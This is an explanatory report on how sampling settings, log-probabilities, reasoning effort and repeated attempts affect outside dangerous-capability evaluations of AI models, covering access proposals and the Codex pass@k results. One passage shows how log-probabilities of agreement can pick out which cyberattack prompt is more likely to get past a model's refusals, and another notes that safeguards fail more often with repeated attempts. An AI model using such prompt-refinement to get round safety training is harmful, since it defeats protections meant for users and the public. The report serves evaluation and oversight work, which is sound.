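# Sampling settings, log-probabilities and reasoning budgets in outside evaluations of AI models

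## How a language model samples its answers and what an evaluator could control

An outside evaluator is an organisation that tests an AI model it did not build. Some are government bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, and others are independent groups, such as METR and Apollo Research. Much of their work is dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether a model can do something that would cause serious harm if misused, such as breaking into a company's network or guiding a novice through producing a pathogen. Developers weigh the results when deciding whether to release a model, and governments use them to track new risks. The most worrying error is a false negative, which *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes as a case where a model has a dangerous capability and the test fails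 to detect it.

Most evaluators have no direct access to the model, so they send text to the developer's programming interface (API) and read the response. Each request also includes settings that affect how the model produces its answer, and the response may include numbers as well as text. Both the settings and the numbers matter to test results, and following the model through a single step of writing shows why.

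### From logits to a drawn token

A language model reads and produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For example, "computation" might consist of the tokens "com", "put" and "ation" (Bucknall and Trager, 2023, *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*). To write an answer, the model uses all the text so far to compute a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the system draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The system then adds the token to the text and repeats the process.

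The formula is the softmax function. If zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is a number called the temperature, the probability of token i is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary. The exponential makes each score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to one. Only the gaps between logits count, since adding the same number to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. A temperature below 1 widens those gaps and a temperature above 1 narrows them.

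Suppose a model with a vocabulary of only three tokens has to continue the sentence "The capital of Australia is". It gives "Sydney" a logit of 2, the correct answer "Canberra" 1, and "Melbourne" 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials of these logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so "Sydney" has a probability of 7.39 / 11.11, or 66.5%. The same arithmetic at two other temperatures gives the rest of the table.

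| Token | Logit | T = 0.2 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 2 | 99.3% | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Canberra | 1 | 0.67% | 24.5% | 28.9% |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.0045% | 9.0% | 14.8% |

An evaluator who asks once at temperature 0.2 will almost certainly record a wrong answer. If the evaluator asks the same model ten times, the chance of seeing "Canberra" at least once is 6.5% at temperature 0.2 and 94% at temperature 1.

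Evaluators should not necessarily raise the temperature, because long answers offer many chances to go wrong. If a model writes a 200-token computer program in which any wrong token is fatal, and it picks a right token 99% of the time, the program will be correct 13% of the time. If a higher temperature lowers the rate for each token to 98%, the program will be correct less than 2% of the time.

At temperature zero the formula would divide by zero, so by convention the system always takes the token with the highest logit. Although this should produce the same answer every time, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, warns in its July 2026 guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, that outputs can still vary, for instance because of how a provider batches requests.

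Two further settings shorten the list of candidates before the draw. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens and discards the rest. Top-p, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach p. In the example, with temperature at 1, a top-p of 0.9 keeps "Sydney" and "Canberra", which together hold 91% of the probability, and drops "Melbourne". The remaining probabilities are then rescaled to 73% for "Sydney" and 27% for "Canberra". A top-p of 0.5 keeps only "Sydney". A tight top-p is a harsher restriction than a low temperature because it can make the right answer impossible to draw, not just rare, however many times the evaluator asks.

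According to *Create chat completion*, a reference page for OpenAI's public interface, customers can set temperature anywhere from 0 to 2, with a default of 1. OpenAI recommends changing either temperature or top-p but not both. Customers can also use logit bias to add a number between −100 and 100 to the logit of any token they name, which at the extremes forbids or forces the token. OpenAI also warns that support for parameters differs between models, particularly newer reasoning models, which produce working before they answer. Anthropic allows customers less control. According to its *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, Claude models from version 4.7 onwards return an error for any temperature below 1, so a customer testing one of those models could not reproduce the first column of the table.

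### Four views of the probabilities

An evaluator who sees only the sampled token "Sydney" cannot tell whether its probability was close to 1 or close to that of "Canberra". Developers can show this by supplying log-probabilities. A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of its probability, so likelier tokens have values closer to zero. At temperature 1, "Sydney" has a log-probability of −0.41, "Canberra" −1.41 and "Melbourne" −2.41.

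The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. Logarithms are convenient because they turn that product into a sum. If an answer begins with "Canberra" at 24.5% and continues with two tokens at 90% and 80%, its log-probability is −1.41 − 0.11 − 0.22, or −1.74, which corresponds to a probability of about 18%. The probability of a passage of several hundred tokens can be too small to write conveniently as a decimal, but its log-probability is still an ordinary negative number.

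"Access to log-probabilities" can mean several different things, and an evaluator needs to know which is on offer.

The narrowest form of log-probability access gives only the log-probability of each token the model produced. An evaluator can use these to calculate how likely that answer was, but not how likely any other answer was.

A wider version adds the most likely alternatives at each position, up to 20 in OpenAI's interface. An evaluator who sampled "Sydney" would learn that "Canberra" came second, at 24.5%. The alternatives cover only the answer the model produced, so they show how likely a different next token was but not how the answer would have continued from it. When a token falls outside the 20 most likely, the interface returns −9999.0 instead of its real log-probability.

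The full set of logits covers every token in the vocabulary at each position. An evaluator who has it can recompute next-token probabilities at any temperature, or apply a different top-p, without resending the request.

In scoring, the evaluator supplies a text, and the interface returns the log-probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. Bucknall and Trager describe a version in which the user names particular tokens and sees their logits or probabilities at each position. Scoring suits questions such as "how likely is this model to write this particular dangerous instruction?", because the evaluator doesn't have to keep sampling until the instruction appears. A list of 20 alternatives is a poor substitute because it may omit the token of interest.

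### Three ways to spend computation

Sampling settings determine how the system draws each token, and other settings determine how many tokens it generates. Test-time compute is the computation used in running a model rather than training it. An evaluator can increase it by raising the reasoning effort, the token budget or the number of attempts.

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. OpenAI's interface lists seven values, from "none" to "max", though not every model supports all of them. Anthropic's version has five levels, from "low" to "max". Anthropic's *Effort* explains that the setting affects every token in a response, including requests to use outside tools. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* adds that at a higher level, a model reads more files, does more checking and gets further through a multi-step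 task before coming back to the user. In a test of hacking skill, these differences could easily determine whether the model succeeds.

An evaluator who doesn't set the effort level gets the default, which can change between models. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* notes that a request with no effort value runs at "medium" on that model but ran at "high" on its predecessor, Claude Opus 5. The amount of work at a given level can also differ, since the newer model tends to reason more per turn at the same setting. Two models tested at "high" may therefore not have had the same resources. For evaluators who want to measure the most a model can do, Anthropic's advice on Claude Fable 5.2 is to use "max", even though it often adds only a little to the level below.

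The token budget is the most tokens a model may use on one attempt at a task, whereas the effort level influences how many it tends to use. On both companies' interfaces, the limit for a single response counts reasoning as well as the visible answer. With a high effort level and a small limit, a model can therefore use all its tokens on reasoning and never reach an answer. OpenAI's interface gives "length" as the reason such a response stopped. An evaluator who does not check for this will score an unfinished answer as a wrong one. Anthropic suggests a starting limit of 64,000 tokens for Claude Opus 5 at its two highest effort levels.

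That limit applies to one response. An agent, a model that uses tools to work through a long task, may need hundreds of responses for a single attempt, so the budget for the attempt has to cover all of them. Anthropic associates its second-highest effort level with tasks that run for more than 30 minutes on budgets in the millions of tokens.

The number of attempts is the simplest of the three. The evaluator runs the same task repeatedly and counts how often the model succeeds, or reports pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. With best-of-n, the evaluator draws n outputs and keeps the one that a checker or scoring model rates highest. OpenAI's interface can return up to 128 answers to one prompt and charges for the tokens in all of them. Where an interface returns only one, the evaluator can resend the request if the developer's rate limits and the evaluator's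 funds allow it. The usefulness of extra attempts also depends on the sampling settings, because repeating a question at a low temperature, such as 0.2, tends to produce the same answer.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

Researchers who study AI audits sort evaluators' access into categories borrowed from security and software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines the three main ones. With black-box access, an evaluator designs inputs, sends them to the system and studies the outputs. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the system's inner workings, such as the probabilities used in sampling or the activity of some of the model's artificial neurons. White-box access is full access, including the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the ability to train it further.

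Grey-box access covers a wide range, as Casper and colleagues point out, and its boundaries differ between papers. Casper and colleagues treat further training as a white-box technique, while Charnock and colleagues class training on the evaluator's own data as grey-box and only more specialised forms as white-box. Both papers class log-probabilities as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues also include logits and the ability to choose the sampling algorithm and adjust its parameters. Read literally, that makes changing the temperature a form of grey-box access, although paying customers have been able to do it on many models.

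Neither paper's table of access methods includes reasoning effort, token budget or number of attempts. These settings change which outputs come back without exposing the model's internals, so they fit most naturally under black-box access. A reader can therefore learn little from the access label about how hard a test pushed the model. For example, a developer could grant grey-box access, including log-probabilities, and still cap each attempt at a few thousand tokens.

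*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box testing is the minimum an informative audit needs, in part because the outputs faithfully show how the system would behave in practice. This advantage holds only for the settings the auditor used. The system may behave differently for someone who runs it for longer or asks a hundred times instead of once.

### A weak model or a restricted test

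Elicitation means drawing out a model's full capability in a test. It includes finding good prompts and suitable tools as well as choosing the settings described above. According to guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a test without elicitation can underestimate a model because default settings may hide some of its capabilities. A test can also overestimate a model if the evaluator tunes the settings so closely to the test questions that the score becomes a poor guide to performance on other tasks.

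A model may therefore score low either because it lacks the capability or because the test kept the capability from showing. Charnock and colleagues suggest that full evaluation reports and transcripts could help distinguish genuine limits from inadequate testing. This should work well for some restrictions, such as a token limit, where the transcript breaks off when the limit is reached, but other restrictions leave no such trace.

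Two models could each score 5% on a large set of hacking tasks, with one attempt per task, for different reasons. The first has a one in twenty chance of solving any task on each attempt, while the second reliably solves one task in twenty and can never solve the others. Given twenty independent attempts per task, the first would solve about 64% of the tasks at least once, and the second would still solve 5%. The first is therefore far more useful to an attacker who can check the results and try again. An evaluator limited to one attempt per task cannot tell the two models apart by their scores, and their transcripts might look much alike too.

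## Research proposals for evaluator access, 2023 to 2026

An outside evaluator can change a model's temperature, reasoning effort or number of attempts only if the developer allows it. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have proposed what developers should allow. Two of the proposals cover sampling settings and token probabilities in some detail, but neither lists reasoning effort or token budget. Under others, evaluators would get whatever access a test requires and would work out the details with developers.

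### What safety researchers needed in 2023

Bucknall and Trager wanted to find the minimum access outside researchers need to do useful safety work on a model its developer keeps private. They sorted access into five categories: sampling from the model, training it further, inspecting its internals, modifying them, and receiving background information such as details of the training data. The sampling category covers sending prompts and collecting outputs automatically, seeing the logits or probabilities of tokens, and choosing the sampling algorithm and adjusting its parameters, such as temperature.

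One study examined which forms of access researchers use by collecting safety papers from five AI organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and later papers that cited them. After filtering, 66 papers remained, 15 of them on evaluation, and the study recorded the access used in each. It also included interviews with 12 researchers, four of whom worked on evaluations. Nearly all the interviews lasted about half an hour.

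Evaluators needed comparatively little access. Their papers mostly relied on sending prompts and reading the replies, and interviewees thought there was still plenty to learn that way. Interviewees did complain about cost. A PhD student developing evaluation methods said that experiments large enough for statistically significant results were expensive unless OpenAI provided credits. Bucknall and Trager treat repeated attempts as part of basic sampling, so price is the main limit on attempts in their work.

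Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, came to a similar view after studying six developers. They found that many developers let outsiders sample from their models but that thorough research could be expensive, and they recommended subsidised access. A hacking evaluation with 200 tasks, 20 attempts per task and a million tokens per attempt would use 4 billion tokens, which would cost $40,000 at $10 per million tokens. A developer that charged full price could therefore keep many university groups to one or two attempts per task without setting a formal limit.

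Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build "research APIs", through which trusted researchers could view logits and choose and modify sampling algorithms. They argued that logits are important for research on robustness, meaning how well a model performs on unusual or hostile inputs, and that evaluators need token probabilities to calculate cross-entropy and perplexity, two standard measures of performance. They also argued that sampling settings can greatly change a model's behaviour, so evaluators need to vary them to see its full range.

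Cross-entropy is the average log-probability a model gives to the tokens of a text, with the sign reversed. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy. The three-token answer beginning with "Canberra" in the earlier example had log-probabilities of −1.41, −0.11 and −0.22, so its cross-entropy is 0.58 and its perplexity about 1.8. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 1.8 equally likely tokens. Evaluators usually calculate perplexity on text the model did not write, so they need scoring rather than log-probabilities for the model's own output.

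The survey gives these requests only modest support. The robustness sample contained just seven papers, and none of the seven themes that Bucknall and Trager drew from the interviews concerns logits or sampling settings. Their point about the range of behaviour is a good argument rather than a finding, and the effect of temperature in the three-token example supports it.

They were writing in October 2023, almost a year before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. That probably explains why their list doesn't include reasoning effort or token budgets.

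### What text alone can hide

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit, and most of their case was for white-box access. Providing token probabilities is a much smaller step, but it helps with part of the same problem.

Evaluators can try only a tiny share of the prompts a model might receive, so their results depend on which prompts they choose. Citing Casper and colleagues, Charnock and colleagues add that black-box methods have proved unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour).

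Suppose an evaluator writes two versions of a request for help with a cyberattack. The probability that the reply opens with a word of agreement is 0.001% for the first version and 1% for the second. If the evaluator sends each version 20 times, the first will almost certainly produce only refusals, and the second has an 82% chance of doing the same. The two versions would probably look equally useless from the text alone. With the log-probabilities of agreement, −11.5 and −4.6, the evaluator can see that the second version makes it a thousand times more likely and is the one to develop. The evaluator would still have to read complete answers, because a reply that opens with agreement may contain nothing dangerous.

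This method needs either scoring or a list of alternatives long enough to include the word that signals agreement. It does not apply to long tasks, such as working through a company's network, where no single token marks success. Casper and colleagues' broader argument for white-box access has had more influence than anything specific to token probabilities. For example, Tlaie and Farrell's *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) called for controlled but substantial access to model internals and information about training data.

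### Three levels of access

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a common way to describe how much access an evaluator has received, after noticing that companies, evaluators and governments had none. They drew on company and evaluator reports, existing standards, research on models with public weights, and discussions with experts. Their proposal covers what evaluators can do with the model, what the developer tells them and how long they have, and combines these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. The table shows the parts that concern sampling and testing time.

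| Level | Sampling controls and token probabilities | What the developer discloses about its configuration | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | None listed | System prompt, tools and permissions | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, grey-box | Choice of sampling algorithm and its parameters; log-probabilities | Also inference-time settings, such as sampling parameters, and non-public tool configurations | At least 20 business days |
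| AL3, white-box | Also full access to logits | Also the design of the software around the model | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for cases such as a release decision that depends on the evaluation. They think AL2 is clearly achievable for the leading companies today.

The main reason given for including log-probabilities is that evaluators could get more precise results from fewer samples, which would also help when time is short. The argument for sampling controls is that they would help outsiders interpret and check the results a developer reports.

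Their scheme leaves some doubt about which token probabilities an AL2 evaluator would see. They describe log-probabilities as those of the output tokens and don't mention scoring. They class logits as grey-box in their list of methods, but leave them out of AL2 and put full access to them in AL3. An AL2 evaluator could work out how likely the model's own answer was. But the evaluator could not compare the two cyberattack prompts unless the developer also supplied alternatives or scoring, because the model never produced the word of agreement.

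Charnock and colleagues grade disclosure as minimal, substantial or comprehensive, and class a developer's own sampling settings as substantial information. An evaluator who can choose any temperature may still not know which one the developer used. If a developer reports that its model solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks and an outside evaluator gets 4%, the evaluator needs the developer's settings to find out why. With those settings, the evaluator can also tell whether a test resembled the product that people will use.

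Charnock and colleagues put these settings in the middle grade because a leak of sensitive configurations could harm security or expose a company's intellectual property. That reasoning seems sound for non-public tool configurations, which they place in the same grade, but less convincing for temperature, since OpenAI publishes its default. "Inference-time settings" could also cover reasoning effort and token budget, but sampling parameters are the only example they give.

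None of the three levels gives evaluators control over reasoning effort or token budget. They address the number of attempts indirectly, through the time available for testing. Charnock and colleagues note that rate limits on a public interface can prevent evaluators from getting statistically significant results, and that longer testing periods let them repeat their tests. At a limit of a million tokens per minute, the 4-billion-token hacking evaluation would take nearly three days of continuous running. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, so one evaluation of that size would have taken up much of their time.

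Charnock and colleagues also match the levels to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators. In their reading, AL1 corresponds to the Code's "best practice", AL2 to "the state of the art" and AL3 to "more innovative" methods. They place AL2 at the state of the art because companies have already offered what it contains. However, their example for log-probabilities is an OpenAI guide for customers, and for sampling controls they cite Bucknall and Trager's catalogue of customer interfaces. These precedents show that developers can provide the controls, but they are weaker evidence that the controls are state of the art in evaluation. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on public information and that others may read the Code differently.

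### Whether temperature belongs with grey-box access

According to Bucknall and Trager's catalogue of interfaces as of 10 August 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic let customers set temperature, and Google let them set top-k and top-p. Only OpenAI showed log-probabilities, for up to five of the most likely tokens. Read literally, the 2026 scheme would give an AL1 evaluator less control over sampling than a paying customer had in 2023.

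The classification also fits poorly with Charnock and colleagues' own definition of grey-box access as limited access to a model's internals. An evaluator who changes the temperature gets different text, but still sees only text. An evaluator who knows the temperature can estimate probabilities by sampling many times. If "Canberra" opens 245 of 1,000 replies at temperature 1, with no top-p or top-k limit, its probability is about 24.5%. This estimate comes from the replies, and the evaluator could make it without changing the temperature, as long as the developer disclosed the default.

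Some changes to the sampling algorithm are rightly classed as grey-box. An evaluator might write a new rule for choosing tokens, such as one that follows several likely continuations in parallel and keeps the most probable, which requires the probabilities at every step. Listing such changes separately from adjustments to temperature, top-p or top-k would be clearer.

Charnock and colleagues say the main risk of providing log-probabilities is that someone could use them to work out details of a model's design. They describe no such risk for temperature. But if both come as part of AL2, a developer that refuses AL2 to protect its design would also withhold control over temperature.

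Newer Claude models reject any temperature below 1, so an evaluator who needs a lower value would need a special arrangement. That is a good reason to include temperature in AL1 explicitly.

### Asking for enough access

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, whose members include evaluation organisations, published AEF-1, a standard by Stosz and colleagues that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Its central requirement on access, as quoted by Charnock and colleagues, is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". They report that it also recommends giving evaluators system prompts, information about training, the developer's internal results and known vulnerabilities where relevant, and letting them train the model further if its users can. Charnock and colleagues object that neither AEF-1 nor the EU Code explains concretely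 when an evaluator needs each method of access.

SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped develop AEF-1, describes how it applies the requirement in more specific terms in *SecureBio's Principles and Practices for Model Assessment*. It tests models before release in a form as close as possible to the one users will get, including "reasoning settings", a control missing from both detailed lists. It publishes the configurations it had for each evaluation and says in its public report if it considers its access insufficient.

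Testing a model as users will get it may not reveal the most it can do. If a product runs at medium effort by default, a test at that level will reflect typical use but could understate what a determined attacker would achieve. An evaluator concerned with dangerous capabilities should ask for every effort level that users can select, and preferably for the highest one the developer can run.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, consider the companies that build AI models as well as the models themselves. They argue that access should be proportional to an audit's scope and to the level of confidence it is meant to provide, and they define four such levels, called AI Assurance Levels. The first matches the best current practice. The second involves more non-public information and relies less on the company's word. They consider the top two not yet feasible.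 Their summary lists access to model internals, training processes, records of computing use and staff interviews, but not sampling settings, log-probabilities or reasoning budgets. An appendix has a longer, non-exhaustive list of access types. They prefer a flexible framework because audits differ in purpose.

Several of the principles proposed by Brundage and colleagues would still affect these controls. They want auditors to choose their own methods and measures, and audits to be reproducible wherever feasible. Another team could hardly reproduce a hacking test without knowing the temperature, effort level, token budget and number of attempts. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. For example, if a developer lowered a model's default effort from "high" to "medium", results at the old default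 would no longer reliably show how the model behaves for most users.

These proposals are not fully independent of one another. Bucknall, Trager, Casper and Stosz all co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, and Casper also worked on the AL1 to AL3 scheme. Agreement between the papers partly reflects a small field in which the same people write together.

### A list or a general clause

Evaluators can check the access they receive against a list, for example by confirming that they could set the temperature, whereas "sufficient" access leaves room for argument, often in the few days before a release. In *Comments for NIST's "Zero Draft" on Testing, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation*, Fryc told the US standards agency that without a clear rule, companies are unlikely to grant more than the bare minimum, because access costs money and puts intellectual property and security at risk. That is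 one person's prediction, but Miles Brundage, who spent seven years at OpenAI, described a similar lack of pressure to Fortune (2026). He said that companies are working out the norms for themselves and that "there's no one forcing them to work with third-party experts".

Charnock and colleagues expect that companies and evaluators who follow a shared standard would also spend less time negotiating. The field still has no common operational definition of access, according to RUSI's *Key Takeaways on the Challenges in Frontier AI Governance*, a summary of an event that the British security think tank held for about 40 experts.

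A general clause is also weak in capability tests because an evaluator may not realise that access was insufficient. The two models that each scored 5% on hacking tasks looked equally capable, although one would solve far more with repeated attempts. An evaluator who could not repeat the tasks might sincerely report that access was adequate.

The best argument for a general clause is that lists go out of date quickly. A developer could have followed Bucknall and Trager's 2023 recommendations in full, providing logits and a choice of sampling algorithms, and still have held a 2026 model to its lowest reasoning effort. Tests also differ in what they need. A multi-day hacking exercise needs a large token budget and many attempts, and log-probabilities would add little. Log-probabilities may be the most useful control for an evaluator who wants to know how likely a model is to write a particular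 dangerous sentence. Giving every evaluator every control would expose developers to security risks for no benefit. Bucknall and Trager say that researchers should get only the access their project needs.

Developers also prefer flexibility. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes its aim as "rigorous, secure, and fit-for-purpose" outside assessment "where appropriate". This aim is sensible, but it leaves open who decides what is fit for purpose. If the developer decides, a general clause adds little to existing voluntary arrangements.

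A rule could also tie outside access to what a company's own staff have. The Future of Life Institute (2026) welcomed draft EU rules under which the European Commission could obtain every level of access that a provider gives its employees. Such a rule would cover new controls without having to name them. If the company's testers could run a model for 50 million tokens per attempt, so could the Commission. Independent evaluators would need a similar rule. They would also need to know what access the staff have, which a company may not reveal. The rule would not help if the staff had never tried long runs.

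A general duty with a short list of minimum requirements would deal with most of these problems. The duty would cover controls nobody has thought of yet, and the list would set the minimum for now: sampling settings, reasoning effort, token budget and enough attempts to measure a success rate, with log-probabilities for tests that can use them. A developer could still withhold an item but would have to explain why in writing. The evaluator would publish the settings used for each result. Someone would have to keep the list current. Charnock and colleagues expect to revise their own access levels as evaluation methods change, and reasoning effort and token budget are obvious candidates for the first revision.

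## Repeated attempts and temperature in the Codex experiment

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a family of GPT models that OpenAI researchers had trained further on 159 gigabytes of public Python code. The largest model solved 29% of a set of programming problems with one attempt at each, and 72% with 100 attempts at each. The researchers also found that the best temperature depends on the number of attempts, so an evaluator who controls only one of these settings may not get the full benefit of it.

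### The HumanEval problems

Chen and colleagues wrote the 164 problems in HumanEval by hand, because the training data included much of GitHub, a code-sharing site where solutions to existing puzzles were easy to find. Each problem gives the name of a function and a short description of what it should do, and the model writes the code. An attempt succeeds if the code passes all of the problem's unit tests, which are automatic checks that run the function on chosen inputs. Each problem has 7.7 tests on average.

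The table shows the share of problems that each of the three models solved. The number in each name is the model's size in parameters, or weights. GPT-J is a public model from outside OpenAI.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 11.6% | 15.7% | 27.7% |
| Codex 300M | 13.2% | 20.4% | 36.3% |
| Codex 12B | 28.8% | 46.8% | 72.3% |

The paper's abstract gives a slightly lower figure, 70.2%, for the last cell. The small Codex model scored higher with 100 attempts than a model 40 times its size did with one. GPT-J and the small Codex model score almost the same with one attempt but differ by nearly nine points with 100. An evaluator limited to one attempt per problem would have missed most of that difference.

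### From one attempt to many

The score in each column is pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. For a single task, it follows from the chance of success on one attempt, p. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 2% success rate has an 18% chance of solving the task within 10 attempts and a 64% chance within 50. Chen and colleagues show a HumanEval problem that Codex 12B solved on only 0.5% of attempts. At that rate, the model has a 39% chance of solving the problem within 100 attempts.

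When p is small, pass@k depends almost entirely on k × p, the expected number of successes. Halving p and doubling k leaves pass@k nearly unchanged. This gives a rough way to compare the effect of a poorly chosen temperature, which lowers p, with that of a cap on attempts, which lowers k.

The formula assumes that every attempt is independent of the earlier ones. A real attacker can read the error message from a failed attempt and change the next one, so the formula may understate what a persistent user would achieve.

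### Estimating pass@k from a limited run

An evaluator doesn't know p and has to estimate pass@k from a limited number of attempts. Running exactly k attempts and recording whether any succeeded gives a very noisy answer. Chen and colleagues instead ran n attempts, with n larger than k, counted the c successes, and calculated

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k attempts that contain no success. The Codex experiment used 200 attempts per problem to estimate scores for values of k up to 100.

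Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts, sees 2 successes and wants pass@50. A random 50 of those attempts will exclude the first success with probability 50/100 and, if so, the second with probability 49/99. They will exclude both 24.7% of the time, so the estimated pass@50 is 75%. Putting the observed success rate of 2% into the simpler formula gives 64%.

The two methods differ because the simpler formula allows the same attempt to be drawn more than once from the 100 recorded attempts, while the estimator draws each attempt at most once. A group of 50 with repeats contains fewer distinct attempts, so it is more likely to miss both successes.

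The 75% estimate is preferable, even though 64% would be exactly right if the true rate were 2%, because the evaluator doesn't know the true rate. A task with a true rate of 2% will often produce 0, 1 or 4 successes in 100 attempts. The next table shows the estimate each method would give in those cases.

| Successes in 100 attempts | How often this happens if p = 2% | Simple formula | Estimator |
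|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 27% | 39% | 50% |
| 2 | 27% | 64% | 75% |
| 3 | 18% | 78% | 88% |
| 4 | 9% | 87% | 94% |
| 5 or more | 5% | about 93% | about 98% |
| Average over all runs | | 55% | 64% |

The estimator is too high in some runs and too low in others, but it equals the true value on average. The simple formula is too low on average, because an unlucky run lowers it by more than a lucky run raises it. In a test for dangerous capabilities, that error makes the model look safer than it is.

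Neither method gives a reliable estimate for the first row. A model that fails 100 times in a row could still have a success rate of 3%, since that rate would produce 100 straight failures about 5% of the time. With a 3% success rate, it would have a 78% chance of solving the task within 50 attempts.

### Why an average score cannot predict pass@k

The formula applies to one task at a time, so models with the same average score can be very different, like the two that each scored 5% on hacking tasks. A model with a 2% chance of solving each task has a pass@50 of 64%, while one that always solves 2% of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@50 of 2%.

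Real models fall between these extremes. If Codex 12B's chance of success had been 28.8% per attempt on every HumanEval problem, it would have solved 97% of them within ten attempts. It solved 47%, because its success rate was far higher on some problems than on others.

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) extended the experiment to as many as 10,000 attempts per problem. Its "coverage" is the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, the same measure as pass@k. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults from GitHub, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000.

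The Pythia models, which had less code in their training data, solved none of the same programming problems even in 10,000 attempts. That result is much better evidence of a missing capability than a single failure.

Repeated attempts can also be cheaper for an attacker. At 2024 prices, five attempts per fault with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and fixed 29.6% of the SWE-bench Lite faults, while one attempt per fault with GPT-4o cost $39 and fixed 24%.

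In many of these experiments, coverage rose smoothly with the number of attempts, roughly following a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this puzzling because the chance that every attempt at a given task fails shrinks exponentially, which is much faster than a power law. They confirmed the exponential decline on individual tasks and showed that the slower curve comes from averaging over tasks with very different success rates.

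For example, suppose a test contains equal numbers of tasks at every success rate from 0 to 100%. Averaging (1 − p)ᵏ over all of them gives 1/(k + 1), so the model leaves 9% of tasks unsolved after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. For a single task with a 50% success rate, the chance of ten straight failures is only 0.1%. The model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so the tasks with tiny success rates determine the rest of the curve. The negative logarithm of the average score falls in proportion to k⁻ᵇ when the density of tasks near a success rate of zero is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹.

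Safeguards also fail more often as the number of attempts increases.

An evaluator who can estimate how success rates vary across tasks can forecast the score for more attempts than they could run. Schaeffer and colleagues did this by fitting a curve to the single-attempt success rates. On artificial data with a known answer, their method had about a tenth of the error of the usual approach. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) improved the forecasts further by giving harder problems a larger share of a fixed budget.

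Such forecasts could partly make up for a cap on attempts, but they still require several attempts per task and assume that the pattern continues below the lowest success rate the evaluator could measure.

### The best temperature rises with the number of attempts

Chen and colleagues tried a range of temperatures on a Codex model with 679 million parameters. The best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts. For Codex-S, a version trained further on correct functions, they used 0 for a single attempt and 1 for 100 attempts.

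An example with two problems shows why. At a low temperature, a model solves the first problem 99% of the time and the second 1% of the time. At a high temperature, it solves them 60% and 20% of the time. With one attempt at each problem, the average success rate is 50% at the low temperature and 40% at the high one. With ten attempts, the averages are 55% and 95%. One correct attempt is enough, so the extra mistakes on the first problem at the high temperature hardly matter, and the model is much more likely to solve the second problem at least once.

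Later studies found the same pattern with other models. In *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (2025), lower temperatures tended to work better with few samples and higher ones with many. In *S\*: Test Time Scaling for Code Generation* (2025), raising the temperature to 0.7 improved pass@k on programming problems, but raising it to 0.95 brought no further gain and made some models perform worse.

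Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, made the stronger claim that some hard problems can be solved only at particular temperatures. They tested four Qwen3 models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on five sets of problems. Sampling 1,024 times at each of 12 temperatures solved 7.3 percentage points more problems on average than sampling 1,024 times at a temperature of 0.6. Part of that gain could have come from using 12 times as many samples. To check, they gave one model 13,312 attempts at a single temperature on a mathematics competition, and it solved no more problems than with 1,024. Using several temperatures solved two more of the 30 problems, a gain of 6.7 percentage points.

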